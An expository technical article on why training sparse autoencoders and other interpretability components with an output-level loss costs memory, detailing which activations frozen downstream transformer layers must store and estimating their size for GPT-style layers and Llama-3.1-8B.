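# Memory cost of backpropagating through frozen later layers in interpretability training

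## Why some interpretability methods put the loss at the model's output

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Some methods train a small component inside a large language model while keeping the model's own weights fixed, and score the component by the model's final predictions. Scoring it this way uses a lot of memory because training must send a correction signal backward from the output through every layer after the component. The computer has to store those layers' intermediate results until the signal has passed through them, even though their weights don't change.

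### The model and its two passes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends it through a stack of layers. For each token it carries one vector, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes this vector as a memory that all the layers share. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. If $x_{i-1}$ stands for the residual stream going into layer $i$, and $u_i$ for what that layer computes from it, then

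$$x_i = x_{i-1} + u_i(x_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, L.$$

At the bottom of the stack, the vector holds little more than its token's identity. At the top, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities $y$ for the next token. Any vector or larger array of numbers that the model computes along the way is called an activation.

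The forward pass runs the layers in order, from text to probabilities. In training, a loss function then reduces the result to one number that should be small, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. The backward pass starts at the loss and moves down one layer at a time. At each layer, it uses the gradient with respect to the layer's output to compute the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, which the optimizer uses to update them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which it passes to the layer below.

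Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while something else trains. The backward pass can then skip the gradient for those weights. But if the component being trained comes before the frozen layer, the backward pass must still compute the gradient for the layer's input, because the gradient can reach that component only through the frozen layer.

### Sparse autoencoders and the local loss

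The commonest trained component in this literature is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. A single activation vector usually mixes many concepts, and an SAE tries to rewrite it as a sum of a few directions, called features, that people can interpret one by one. An encoder maps the activation $x_l$ at layer $l$ to a much longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

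$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} x_l + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave their SAEs 46,080 features for the 768-number residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

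The usual loss for an SAE has one term for accuracy and one for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The second term adds up the magnitudes of the entries of $z$, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly this term pushes them toward zero. Some variants drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. The loss is local, since it needs nothing beyond layer $l$. A researcher can run the model up to that layer, save the activations, shuffle them and train many SAEs on them. This loss remains a standard choice. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses the same two kinds of term.

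### Why squared error can be the wrong target

The choice of loss matters because an SAE can use only a limited number of features per token, so its reconstructions always contain some error. This error can make the model's predictions much worse when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4, with an SAE's reconstructions inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. It therefore matters which errors the SAE makes, but the local loss measures only their size.

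To compare errors by their effect, one needs a measure of change at the output. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} ,$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Let $\delta = \hat{x}_l - x_l$ be the reconstruction error. The local loss charges $\delta^\top \delta$ for it, the same price in every direction. For small errors the change at the output is approximately

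$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top J^\top F J\, \delta ,$$

an expression that Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, uses in averaged form to study which parts of an activation a model needs. $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to $x_l$, so it contains everything the downstream layers do to a small disturbance. $F$ describes how strongly the output probabilities react to a change in that final vector. Directions that the later layers amplify are expensive, and those they suppress cost almost nothing.

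A local loss and an output loss can lead an SAE to keep different directions. Suppose an activation has length 10 along direction A and length 1 along direction B, and the SAE can keep only one of them. Dropping A adds 100 to the squared error and dropping B adds 1, so keeping A gives the lower local loss. Now suppose the output's sensitivity to each direction, given by its entry in $J^\top F J$, is 0.001 for A and 1 for B. Dropping A then changes the output by 0.05 nats and dropping B changes it by 0.5, so B is the right one to keep.

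Real models contain directions like A. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy found that two directions carry 90% of the variance of the activations, and that removing the variation along them while keeping the average does not hurt the model's performance. Quemy also shifted the activations by 5% of their typical length in different directions. The output changed by an average of 0.12 nats along the eight directions of highest variance, 0.56 along eight random directions, and 6.0 along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive.

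Braun and colleagues found a similar direction while studying SAEs. In the activations before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the direction of highest variance mostly separates the first token of a text from the rest. Replacing its value at tokens after the first with values from other texts changed the output by only 0.01 nats, the smallest change among the 30 leading directions. Their locally trained SAE still reproduced this direction accurately, and in one cluster had 593 features that pointed partly away from it. An SAE trained on the model's output and later activations had two features in the same cluster.

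A small component can also have a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations* isolates a part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal vector for a concept that typically holds 6–7% of the vector's variance. The experimenters asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and meanwhile swapped the concept for another one. Swapping only the small part put the substitute among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so, rescaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) reduced the number of dimensions in GPT-2's blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping only the eight highest-variance dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions preserved about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity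 was still 145.

The mismatch between variance and importance is worse in some models than in others. Quemy found that in Pythia-70m, a small open model, the high-variance directions are roughly the ones that matter to the output. Salfati reports that very small random noise affects GPT-2's predictions about equally in all 768 dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with Quemy's figures or Salfati's own, because variance would be a good guide to importance if the predictions were equally sensitive to every dimension. The projection result seems to be stronger evidence than the noise result because projection removes whole components, much as an SAE does when it fails to represent them.

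Directions with little average effect on the final layer still contribute to the model's predictions. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) ranked the 2,304 directions of Google's Gemma-2-2B by this average effect and deleted the weakest third. On a scale where 0% means wiping out the activation and 100% means the intact model, prediction quality fell to 92–95%. An SAE on the full activations reached 97–99%, so the deletion did more harm than the SAE's own errors. A direction can have little effect on average and still matter in particular contexts, so it seems better to penalize errors by their effect on the model's actual computation on each text than to fix a list of important directions in advance.

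### The output loss

An output loss does this directly. The SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at layer $l$, and the remaining layers run on it as they would on the original:

$$\hat{x}_l = \mathrm{SAE}(x_l), \qquad \hat{x}_i = \hat{x}_{i-1} + u_i(\hat{x}_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = l+1, \dots, L .$$

The last of these vectors gives altered probabilities $\hat{y}$, and the loss compares them with the probabilities $y$ from an ordinary run on the same text:

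$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The loss compares the model's predictions with the SAE inserted to its original predictions, rather than to the actual next word, because the aim is to explain this model, including its mistakes. Each training step therefore needs two forward passes, one with the SAE and one without, and a backward pass through the run with the SAE. Braun and colleagues call the result an end-to-end SAE. In their GPT-2 experiments, it needed fewer than half as many active features per token as a local SAE for the same quality of prediction.

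An SAE trained only to match the model's outputs may describe a computation that the model does not perform. Braun and colleagues point out that its reconstructions might produce the right probabilities by a different route through the later layers, for instance by exploiting a transformation that the model normally uses for something else. They reduced this risk by adding squared errors at the downstream layers to the loss. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, instead keeps the squared error at the SAE itself and adds the KL term to it.

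*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) raises a more general doubt by arguing that a direction can matter to the model's internal computation while barely affecting its outputs. The argument concerns the final matrix, which produces the output scores. It applies less strongly to an SAE at an earlier layer, because later layers may convert a direction that the matrix can't read into one that it can, and the output loss then reflects that direction's effect. The output loss still doesn't capture computation that changes no prediction on the training text.

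Other trained components use the same kind of loss. Chen and colleagues leave the SAE fixed and train low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices, so that the model with the SAE inserted predicts like the original. Circuit-finding methods can train a mask over the model's parts to find a small subset that reproduces the original output when the rest are switched off. Weight decompositions split the weight matrices into simpler pieces, each with a mask. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) trains these decompositions on the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and decomposed models.

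### The problem and how to judge a remedy

In all these methods, the loss can be computed many layers after the component being trained. For example, Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so an SAE at layer 12 has about half of the model above it. A local loss doesn't involve those later layers, but the gradient of an output loss has to pass through all of them to reach the SAE, and the backward pass through each layer needs activations computed in the forward pass. Memory use therefore grows with the number of layers between the SAE and the output, and with the amount of text in each training step, even if the SAE is small.

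Several remedies exist, and a claim that one of them makes training "cheaper" can refer to quite different things. For each remedy it helps to track three quantities:

- **Peak memory** is the largest amount of memory in use at any one moment of a training step. It decides whether the run fits on a given device at all.
- **Running time** is how long training takes to process a given amount of text. A run that fits may still be too slow to be worth doing.
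- **Fidelity** is how closely the trained component matches the one that the full output loss would have produced, both in the model's predictions with the component inserted and in the features it learns.

A remedy can improve one of these and leave another unchanged or make it worse. Fidelity is the easiest to overlook, because a method that replaces the loss or approximates its gradient can run without an error message and still produce a different component from the one that the original loss and its exact gradient would produce.

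## What a frozen layer must keep for the backward pass

Backpropagating through a frozen layer requires some, but not all, of the activations from its forward pass. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning a model on a GPU that is also serving users, defines a saved activation as a tensor that the forward pass keeps so that the backward pass can compute gradients. Which tensors must be kept depends on the operation and on whether its weights are trainable.

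### Linear maps

Suppose an operation turns $x$ into $y$, and the backward pass has already computed the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, written $\bar y$. The next step is to compute the gradient with respect to $x$:

$$\bar x = J^\top \bar y, \qquad J = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} .$$

This step is called a vector-Jacobian product (VJP) because $J$, the matrix of derivatives, is the operation's Jacobian. The step needs a stored activation only if $J$ depends on the values that went through the operation.

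Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear maps, $y = Wx + b$. The projections that produce attention's queries, keys and values are linear maps, and so are the large matrices of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Their gradients are

$$\bar x = W^\top \bar y, \qquad \bar W = \bar y\, x^\top, \qquad \bar b = \bar y .$$

The input $x$ appears only in the gradient for the weights. If $W$ is frozen, the backward pass skips that gradient, and the computer can discard $x$ once it has computed $y$. The backward pass still needs $W$, which is in memory anyway. *Fed-pilot* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) works through a stack of three linear layers with the middle one frozen. The gradient for the first layer's weights contains the weights of the two later layers and the first layer's input, but not the middle layer's input.

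Freezing also saves time. A trainable linear map computes three products per training step, $Wx$, $W^\top \bar y$ and $\bar y\, x^\top$, which all take the same number of multiplications. A frozen one skips the last, which saves a third of the multiplications. The time saved for a whole model is less than a third. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, timed a forward and backward pass in PyTorch. With all weights trainable, Llama 3 8B took 1.39 seconds and Mistral 7B took 2.09 seconds. With all weights frozen and a gradient requested only for the input, they took 1.13 and 1.55 seconds.

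The addition that writes a layer's result into the residual stream is linear too. For $x_i = x_{i-1} + u_i(x_{i-1})$ the backward step is

$$\bar x_{i-1} = \bar x_i + \left(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{i-1}}\right)^{\!\top} \bar x_i .$$

The first term copies the gradient from above and needs no stored values, so all the values stored for a frozen layer are used to compute the second term.

### Operations that need stored values

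An activation function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, so its backward step multiplies each entry of the gradient by the function's slope at that point:

$$y = \sigma(x), \qquad \bar x = \sigma'(x) \odot \bar y .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The slope depends on $x$, and freezing makes no difference because the function has no weights to freeze. The slope of ReLU is either 0 or 1, so the computer only has to keep one bit per number. GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU whose slopes vary continuously, and their standard backward pass needs the whole input tensor, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation*.

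A normalization layer does have weights, but freezing them saves no stored activations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by its standard deviation $s$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\tilde x = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{s}, \qquad y = \gamma \odot \tilde x + \beta .$$

Changing one entry of $x$ changes the mean and the standard deviation, and through them every entry of $y$. With $h = \gamma \odot \bar y$, the backward step is

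$$\bar x = \frac{1}{s}\Big( h - \mathrm{mean}(h) - \tilde x \,\mathrm{mean}(h \odot \tilde x) \Big).$$

*SLIMFIT* (Ardakani, Haan et al., 2023) derives an equivalent formula and notes that the standardized vector $\tilde x$ remains in it when the layer is frozen. RMSNorm, a simpler version common in recent language models, does not subtract the mean but still divides by a quantity computed from $x$, so it has the same requirement.

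Many recent models also have a gated product in the MLP. Two linear maps read the same input, one result goes through SiLU, and the model multiplies the two entry by entry:

$$y = a \odot b, \qquad \bar a = b \odot \bar y, \qquad \bar b = a \odot \bar y .$$

The gradient with respect to each factor in the product $ab$ contains the other factor. If only $a$ depended on the trained component, the backward pass would need only $b$. An SAE inserted in the residual stream changes the input to both factors, so both have to stay in memory.

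Attention combines products of this kind with a softmax. For one attention head whose queries, keys and values are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each of length $d$,

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV .$$

The backward pass goes through these steps in reverse:

$$\bar V = P^\top \bar O, \qquad \bar P = \bar O V^\top, \qquad \bar S = P \odot (\bar P - r), \qquad \bar Q = \frac{\bar S K}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \bar K = \frac{\bar S^\top Q}{\sqrt d} .$$

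Here $r$ holds the row sums of $P \odot \bar P$. The formulas use $Q$, $K$, $V$ and the attention weights $P$, so the backward pass needs all four even though the projections that produced them are frozen. One copy of $P$ is enough, since the softmax and the product with $V$ use the same tensor. Some implementations recompute $P$ instead of storing it, which changes the byte count considerably.

### A two-layer example

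The difference between the two kinds of operation shows up in a calculation small enough to do by hand. Let the trained component be a single weight $\theta = 2$ that multiplies the input $u = (0.5, 1)$, so its output is $x = (1, 2)$. Two frozen linear layers follow, with a squaring function between them:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = (1, -2), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 (y - 5)^2 .$$

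The forward pass gives

$$h = W_1 x = (3, 1), \qquad a = h^2 = (9, 1), \qquad y = w_2 \cdot a = 7, \qquad \mathcal{L} = 2 .$$

The backward pass starts from $\bar y = y - 5 = 2$ and gives

$$\bar a = 2\, w_2 = (2, -4), \qquad \bar h = 2h \odot \bar a = (12, -8), \qquad \bar x = W_1^\top \bar h = (-12, 20), \qquad \bar\theta = u \cdot \bar x = 14 .$$

Apart from the weights and the output error, this calculation uses only two values from the forward pass, $h$ for the slope of the squaring function and $u$ for the gradient of the trained weight. It doesn't use $x$ or $a$. It would need $x$ to compute the gradient $\bar h\, x^\top$ if $W_1$ were trainable, and $a$ to compute the gradient $\bar y\, a$ if $w_2$ were trainable.

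The backward pass needs $h$ even though its layer is frozen. If $h$ had been $(3, -1)$, every later value in the forward pass, including the squares, the output and the loss, would have been the same, but $\bar h$ would have been $(12, 8)$ and $\bar x$ would have been $(36, 4)$. Without the squaring function, the two frozen layers would be equivalent to one fixed matrix, and the gradient could pass through them with no stored activations.

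PyTorch's documentation on automatic differentiation uses squaring as its example of a function that saves its input, and explains how to inspect the saved tensors through attributes whose names begin with `_saved`.

### The path from the trained component to the loss

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, state the general rule as their Observation IV.4. It assumes an ordinary backward pass without gradient checkpointing, the technique of recomputing activations instead of storing them. Under that assumption it is enough to store something for two groups of operations:

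- trainable operations whose weight gradient depends on their input, which include linear maps and learned scaling factors but not learned biases;
- nonlinear operations that lie on a path from something trainable to the loss, including products of two computed quantities.

Frozen linear maps don't need to store anything for the backward pass, and neither do operations off the path. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, is linear once the entries are chosen, but the backward pass must zero the same entries, so the computer has to keep either the random mask or the state of the random number generator. The rule gives an upper bound on memory, since neighboring operations can sometimes share one stored tensor.

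For a stack of layers, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a sum. Let $S_j$ be the storage that layer $j$ needs whenever the gradient passes through it, and $D_j$ the extra storage it needs if its own weights are trainable. If $T$ is the set of trainable layers, the stored activations take

$$M = \sum_{j \in T} D_j + \sum_{j \ge \min T} S_j .$$

The second sum runs from the earliest trainable layer to the output, however many layers in between are frozen. For an SAE inserted after layer $l$ of an $L$-layer model, $M$ consists of the SAE's activations plus $S_{l+1} + \dots + S_L$. The output loss adds a fixed amount of memory for the scores over the vocabulary.

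Layers before the component don't appear in the sum. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* gives the example of an image classifier in which only a new last layer is trainable, and says that PyTorch saves no intermediate results until the computation reaches that layer. Training a component near the output therefore takes little activation memory. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, an SAE after layer 24 requires stored activations from two layers, and an SAE after layer 1 requires them from 25. Prompt tuning is the extreme case. It trains only a few vectors placed in front of the embedded text, but Li and colleagues observe that backpropagation must pass through the entire network and that the added vectors also enlarge every stored activation.

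The position of the trainable weights affects memory use more than their number. Zhang and colleagues estimated the memory for fine-tuning ViT-base, an image transformer with 12 blocks, using low-rank adapters and batches of 496 images. The estimate was 47.77 GB with adapters in all 12 blocks, 40.57 GB with adapters in the first six, and 23.44 GB with adapters in the last six. About half of the difference between the first two figures comes from a smaller allowance for the GPU's own software, so freezing the adapters in the last six blocks saves only about 3.7 GB of activations. Moving the trainable adapters from the first six blocks to the last six saves another 17.1 GB, all of it from activations that the first six blocks no longer have to keep. The estimate probably understates the effect for software that stores attention weights, because the calculation doesn't multiply the memory for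 those weights by the number of attention heads.

In *RoSA*, Lodhi, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B by training adapters in one group of layers at a time, always keeping those near the output trainable as well. As they moved the group toward the output, peak memory fell from 12.87 GB to 11.04 GB and then to 9.44 GB. These totals include the model's weights, whose size is fixed, so the activations must have shrunk by a larger proportion. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, training steps for later groups took up to 27% less time because the backward pass stopped sooner.

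The rule also requires the path to lead to the loss. With a local loss, no such path runs through the downstream layers, so they store nothing for the backward pass. Ladder side-tuning applies the same idea to fine-tuning. It trains a small side network that takes the frozen model's activations as input without changing them. Li and colleagues note that the backward pass then never runs through the frozen model.

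If the trained part writes its output back into the frozen network, the memory saving is lost. The paper introducing Rep-Net, a method that attaches small trainable modules to a frozen image network, attributed its low memory use to adding the modules' outputs to the network's own. *Block Selective Reprogramming for On-device Training of Vision Transformers* (Sarkar, Kundu et al., 2024) derived the gradient and found that it still runs through the next frozen block. It attributes the low memory use instead to the networks' convolutions, which are linear, their ReLUs, which need only a binary mask, and the small inputs to the added modules. By the same reasoning, a trained component that only adds a correction to the residual stream needs as much downstream storage as one that replaces the activation.

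### How much freezing saves in practice

Most of the measurements come from parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and freezes the rest. These methods usually put trainable weights in every layer, so the gradient passes through nearly the whole model. *Make Pre-trained Model Reversible* (Liao, Tan and Monz, 2023) compared several of them on BERT-base, with batches of 64 texts of 512 tokens each. Each method trained less than 1% of the parameters but still used more than 75% of the activation memory of full fine-tuning.

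Sarkar and colleagues counted the storage for one block of DeiT-S, a small image transformer. For one image, a trainable block stores about 5.5 MB. A frozen block that the gradient passes through stores about 2.9 MB, made up of 0.87 MB for queries, keys and values, 0.89 MB for the softmax and 1.15 MB for GELU. They treat LayerNorm as linear and assign it no storage in a frozen block, which contradicts the formula above. Each of the block's two LayerNorms must store 197 vectors of 384 numbers, or about 0.3 MB at four bytes per number. Including them brings the frozen block to roughly 3.5 MB, so freezing saves a little over a third of the storage rather than nearly half.

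Other counts are broadly consistent with the corrected figure. Yang and colleagues attribute about 63% of activation memory in a vision transformer and about 74% in LLaMA-13B to nonlinear operations, which leaves about 37% and 26% that freezing could remove. Li and colleagues estimate that the inputs to linear maps make up about 20% of a block's activations in a model with LLaMA's proportions, if the software stores the attention weights. *MISA* (2025) gives a larger saving, with 8 units of storage for a frozen layer with a ReLU MLP and 15 for a trainable one, plus the same attention scores in both cases. For the ReLU, its frozen layer keeps only a mask, so the ratio doesn't carry over to models with GELU or SiLU.

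The number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to memory use. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) reports that IA3, which trains about 0.003% of a model's parameters, was among the most memory-hungry methods in its comparison, at 32 GB. IA3 multiplies activations by learned scaling factors, and the gradient for each factor depends on the activation it multiplies, so that activation must be saved for the backward pass. In *MOLT*'s measurements, the adapter weights, their gradients and the optimizer state together took only 0.4 GiB of a fine-tuning step's memory at every text length, and saved activations made up most of the rest.

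Software doesn't always save as much memory as the mathematics allows. Bhatia and Dangel tested stacks of identical layers in PyTorch 2.2.1 and found that frozen linear layers discarded their inputs, but frozen convolution layers kept theirs unnecessarily. When only the fourth layer of a convolution stack was trainable, memory grew by 512 MiB for each later layer, the same as if those layers had been trainable too. Transformers for text consist mostly of linear layers, so this fault affects them little.

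They are more exposed to a second problem that Bhatia and Dangel describe, in which a neighboring operation keeps the tensor that a frozen layer could have discarded. In ResNet-101, an image network, replacing the convolutions with versions that discard their inputs reduced memory only from 7.83 to 7.78 GiB when nothing but the input needed a gradient. Each convolution's input was the output of a ReLU, and PyTorch's ReLU saves its output. Once the ReLU saved a mask instead, memory fell to 5.24 GiB. In T5, a text model that also uses ReLU, the same kind of replacement reduced peak memory from 28.85 to 22.80 GiB when only the normalization weights were trainable. None of these changes affects the gradient.

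### Mistakes that break the gradient or waste memory

PyTorch uses each tensor's `requires_grad` flag, which indicates whether the tensor needs a gradient, to determine what to save. An operation's output has the flag set if any of its inputs does. PyTorch follows these flags even if they don't match the researcher's intention.

*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder--Decoder LLMs* (2026) points out that freezing a network doesn't stop gradients from flowing through it. PyTorch's no-grad mode does stop them, because it records nothing for the backward pass. If the layers after the SAE run in that mode, the gradient of the output loss can't reach the SAE.

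If the downstream layers run in no-grad mode, the output loss sends no gradient to the SAE. PyTorch raises an error if that is the only loss, but a loss with several terms is more dangerous because training continues. With a sparsity penalty, the SAE trains on the penalty alone, which pushes the features toward zero. With a squared error at the SAE as well, as in Karvonen's version, training produces an ordinary local SAE. Memory use drops sharply in both cases, so the mistake can look like a successful optimization. One way to check is to run the backward pass on the KL term alone and see whether the SAE's weights receive a nonzero gradient. The correct setup turns off `requires_grad` for the model's weights and runs the downstream layers in the default mode. No-grad mode is appropriate for the separate run on the original activations, which only supplies the target probabilities.

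PyTorch treats weights as trainable by default, even if they are left out of the optimizer. If a researcher gives the optimizer only the SAE's weights, the model never changes, but PyTorch still saves the inputs to all the model's linear maps, including those before the SAE, and computes a gradient for every weight. These unused gradients take as much memory as the model's weights if they have the same precision.

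Detaching the activation before it enters the SAE makes PyTorch treat it as a constant, so the backward pass doesn't reach the upstream layers. PyTorch may still have saved those layers' activations during the forward pass, and it can release them only when nothing else in the program refers to them. Running the upstream layers in no-grad mode is safer because PyTorch then never saves their activations. In either case, the downstream weights need `requires_grad` turned off, or the inputs to their linear maps stay in memory.

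Li and colleagues describe a source of wasted computation in software from Hugging Face, whose libraries many researchers use to load and fine-tune models. An older form of gradient checkpointing, called reentrant, works only if the input to a checkpointed section needs a gradient. In a frozen model the embedded text doesn't need one, so Hugging Face's fine-tuning library calls `enable_input_require_grads()`, which marks the embeddings as needing a gradient. Every later layer then inherits this flag. The result is still correct, but even when the trained component is near the output, the backward pass recomputes and passes through all the layers below it to produce a gradient that nothing uses. Running those layers in no-grad mode also prevents this, because their outputs then don't inherit the flag.

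## How many bytes the later layers take

The memory a frozen layer needs depends on the sizes of the tensors it has to keep. A simple way to identify those tensors is to list what a trainable layer stores and remove what freezing makes unnecessary.

### A formula for one layer

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate the stored activations of one trainable layer in a GPT-style transformer as

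$$M_{\text{layer}} = sbh\left(34 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right) \text{ bytes}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of tokens in each text, $b$ is the number of texts processed together, $h$ is the width of the residual stream, and $a$ is the number of attention heads. The MLP widens each vector from $h$ to $4h$ numbers and then narrows it back to $h$. Each number takes two bytes, except for dropout mask entries, which take one. The formula ignores small buffers such as the mean and variance that LayerNorm computes for each token. Its terms are as follows.

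| Saved tensor | Bytes | Needed if the layer is frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the two LayerNorms | $4sbh$ | yes |
| Shared input of the query, key and value projections | $2sbh$ | no |
| Queries and keys | $4sbh$ | yes |
| Values | $2sbh$ | yes |
| Softmax output | $2as^2b$ | yes |
| Dropout mask for the attention weights | $as^2b$ | yes |
| Attention weights after dropout | $2as^2b$ | yes |
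| Input of attention's output projection | $2sbh$ | no |
| Dropout mask after attention | $sbh$ | yes |
| Input of the first MLP matrix | $2sbh$ | no |
| Input of GELU | $8sbh$ | yes |
| Input of the second MLP matrix | $8sbh$ | no |
| Dropout mask after the MLP | $sbh$ | yes |

The four rows marked "no" are inputs of linear maps, which only the weight gradients use. They account for 14 of the 34 units, so a frozen layer needs

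$$M_{\text{frozen}} = sbh\left(20 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right) \text{ bytes}.$$

Researchers normally switch dropout off in a frozen model. This removes all three masks and makes the attention weights after dropout the same tensor as the softmax output, leaving $sbh(18 + 2as/h)$ bytes.

The frozen-layer formula in *MISA* is $abs^2 + 8bsh$, counted in numbers instead of bytes. At two bytes per number it becomes $sbh(16 + 2as/h)$, which is $2sbh$ less than the formula above gives without dropout. The whole difference arises because the layer *MISA* analyzes has one normalization instead of two. The formula also counts two bytes for each entry of the ReLU mask, as much as GELU's input would take, so the total also fits a GELU layer. If the software stored one bit per entry, the mask would take $0.5sbh$ instead of $8sbh$, and the total would fall to $sbh(8.5 + 2as/h)$.

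### How FlashAttention changes the count

The $s^2$ terms come from the attention weights, which hold one number for every pair of tokens in each head. With 32 heads, a width of 4,096 and a text of 8,192 tokens, $5as/h$ is 320, more than nine times the other 34 units.

FlashAttention is a widely used way of computing attention without storing these weights. It works on blocks of queries and keys that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and discards each block of weights after using it. The forward pass keeps the queries, keys, values and the logarithm of the softmax denominator for each query. The backward pass can then recompute any block of the attention weights $P$ from these as needed.

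The backward pass also needs the row sums $r$ of $P \odot \bar P$. Adding them up directly would take an extra sweep over all the blocks. But $\bar P = \bar O V^\top$, so for query $i$

$$r_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, (\bar O_i \cdot V_j) = \bar O_i \cdot \sum_j P_{ij} V_j = \bar O_i \cdot O_i .$$

The attention output $O$ is therefore enough to compute $r$, and FlashAttention already saves $O$. Saving it adds back $2sbh$ bytes that freezing had removed, because $O$ is also the input to attention's output projection. A frozen GPT-style layer without dropout then needs about $20sbh$ bytes, with no term quadratic in $s$. The recomputed attention weights are the same up to rounding, so the trained component doesn't change.

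### Counting the tensors in Llama-3.1-8B

The layers of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B differ from the GPT-style layer in ways that affect the byte count. The model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, so the keys and the values each take 1,024 numbers per token. The layers use RMSNorm, and their MLPs have a gated product of width 14,336 instead of the single GELU in the GPT-style formula.

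Suppose a researcher inserts an SAE after layer 16 and trains it on 8,192 tokens at a time, with activations in 16-bit precision and FlashAttention. Each of the sixteen downstream layers then keeps these tensors for every token:

| Saved tensor | Numbers | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the normalization before attention | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Queries | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Keys | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Values | 1,024 | 2,048 |
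| Attention output | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Softmax denominators (32-bit) | 32 | 128 |
| Input of the normalization before the MLP | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Input of SiLU | 14,336 | 28,672 |
| Output of SiLU | 14,336 | 28,672 |
| Other factor of the gated product | 14,336 | 28,672 |
| **Total** | **61,472** | **123,008** |

At 0.123 MB per token, the stored activations take 1.01 GB per layer for 8,192 tokens, or 16.1 GB for sixteen layers. (One GB here is a billion bytes; a GiB is about 7% larger.) The model's 8 billion weights also take about 16 GB in 16-bit precision, so storing the activations doubles the memory the frozen model needs.

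The total is about $30h$ bytes per token, compared with $20h$ for the GPT-style layer. Sharing keys and values between heads saves some memory, but the gated MLP uses much more, and its three tensors make up 70% of the total. A trainable layer would also have to store the inputs to the query, key and value projections and to the MLP's matrices, another 22,528 numbers per token. Freezing therefore removes about 27% of the storage, close to the 26% implied by the share that Yang and colleagues attribute to nonlinear operations in LLaMA-13B.

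Actual memory use depends on how the software groups operations into kernels, the programs that run on the GPU. A fused kernel performs several operations in one program and can avoid saving the results in between. Four differences matter most here:

- **Normalization in 32-bit precision.** Many implementations convert the input of RMSNorm to 32 bits before squaring it. If separate PyTorch operations do this work, the backward pass keeps the 32-bit copy, which adds 8,192 bytes per token for each of the two normalizations. The sixteen layers then take 18.3 GB.
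- **Copied keys and values.** Some code copies the 8 key and value heads to match the 32 query heads before calling the attention kernel, which then saves the enlarged tensors. This adds 12,288 bytes per token per layer. With the 32-bit normalization as well, the total is 19.9 GB.
- **A fused gated product.** A kernel that computes SiLU and the multiplication together can save only the two inputs and recompute SiLU's output later. Without the other two additions, this reduces the total from 16.1 to 12.4 GB.
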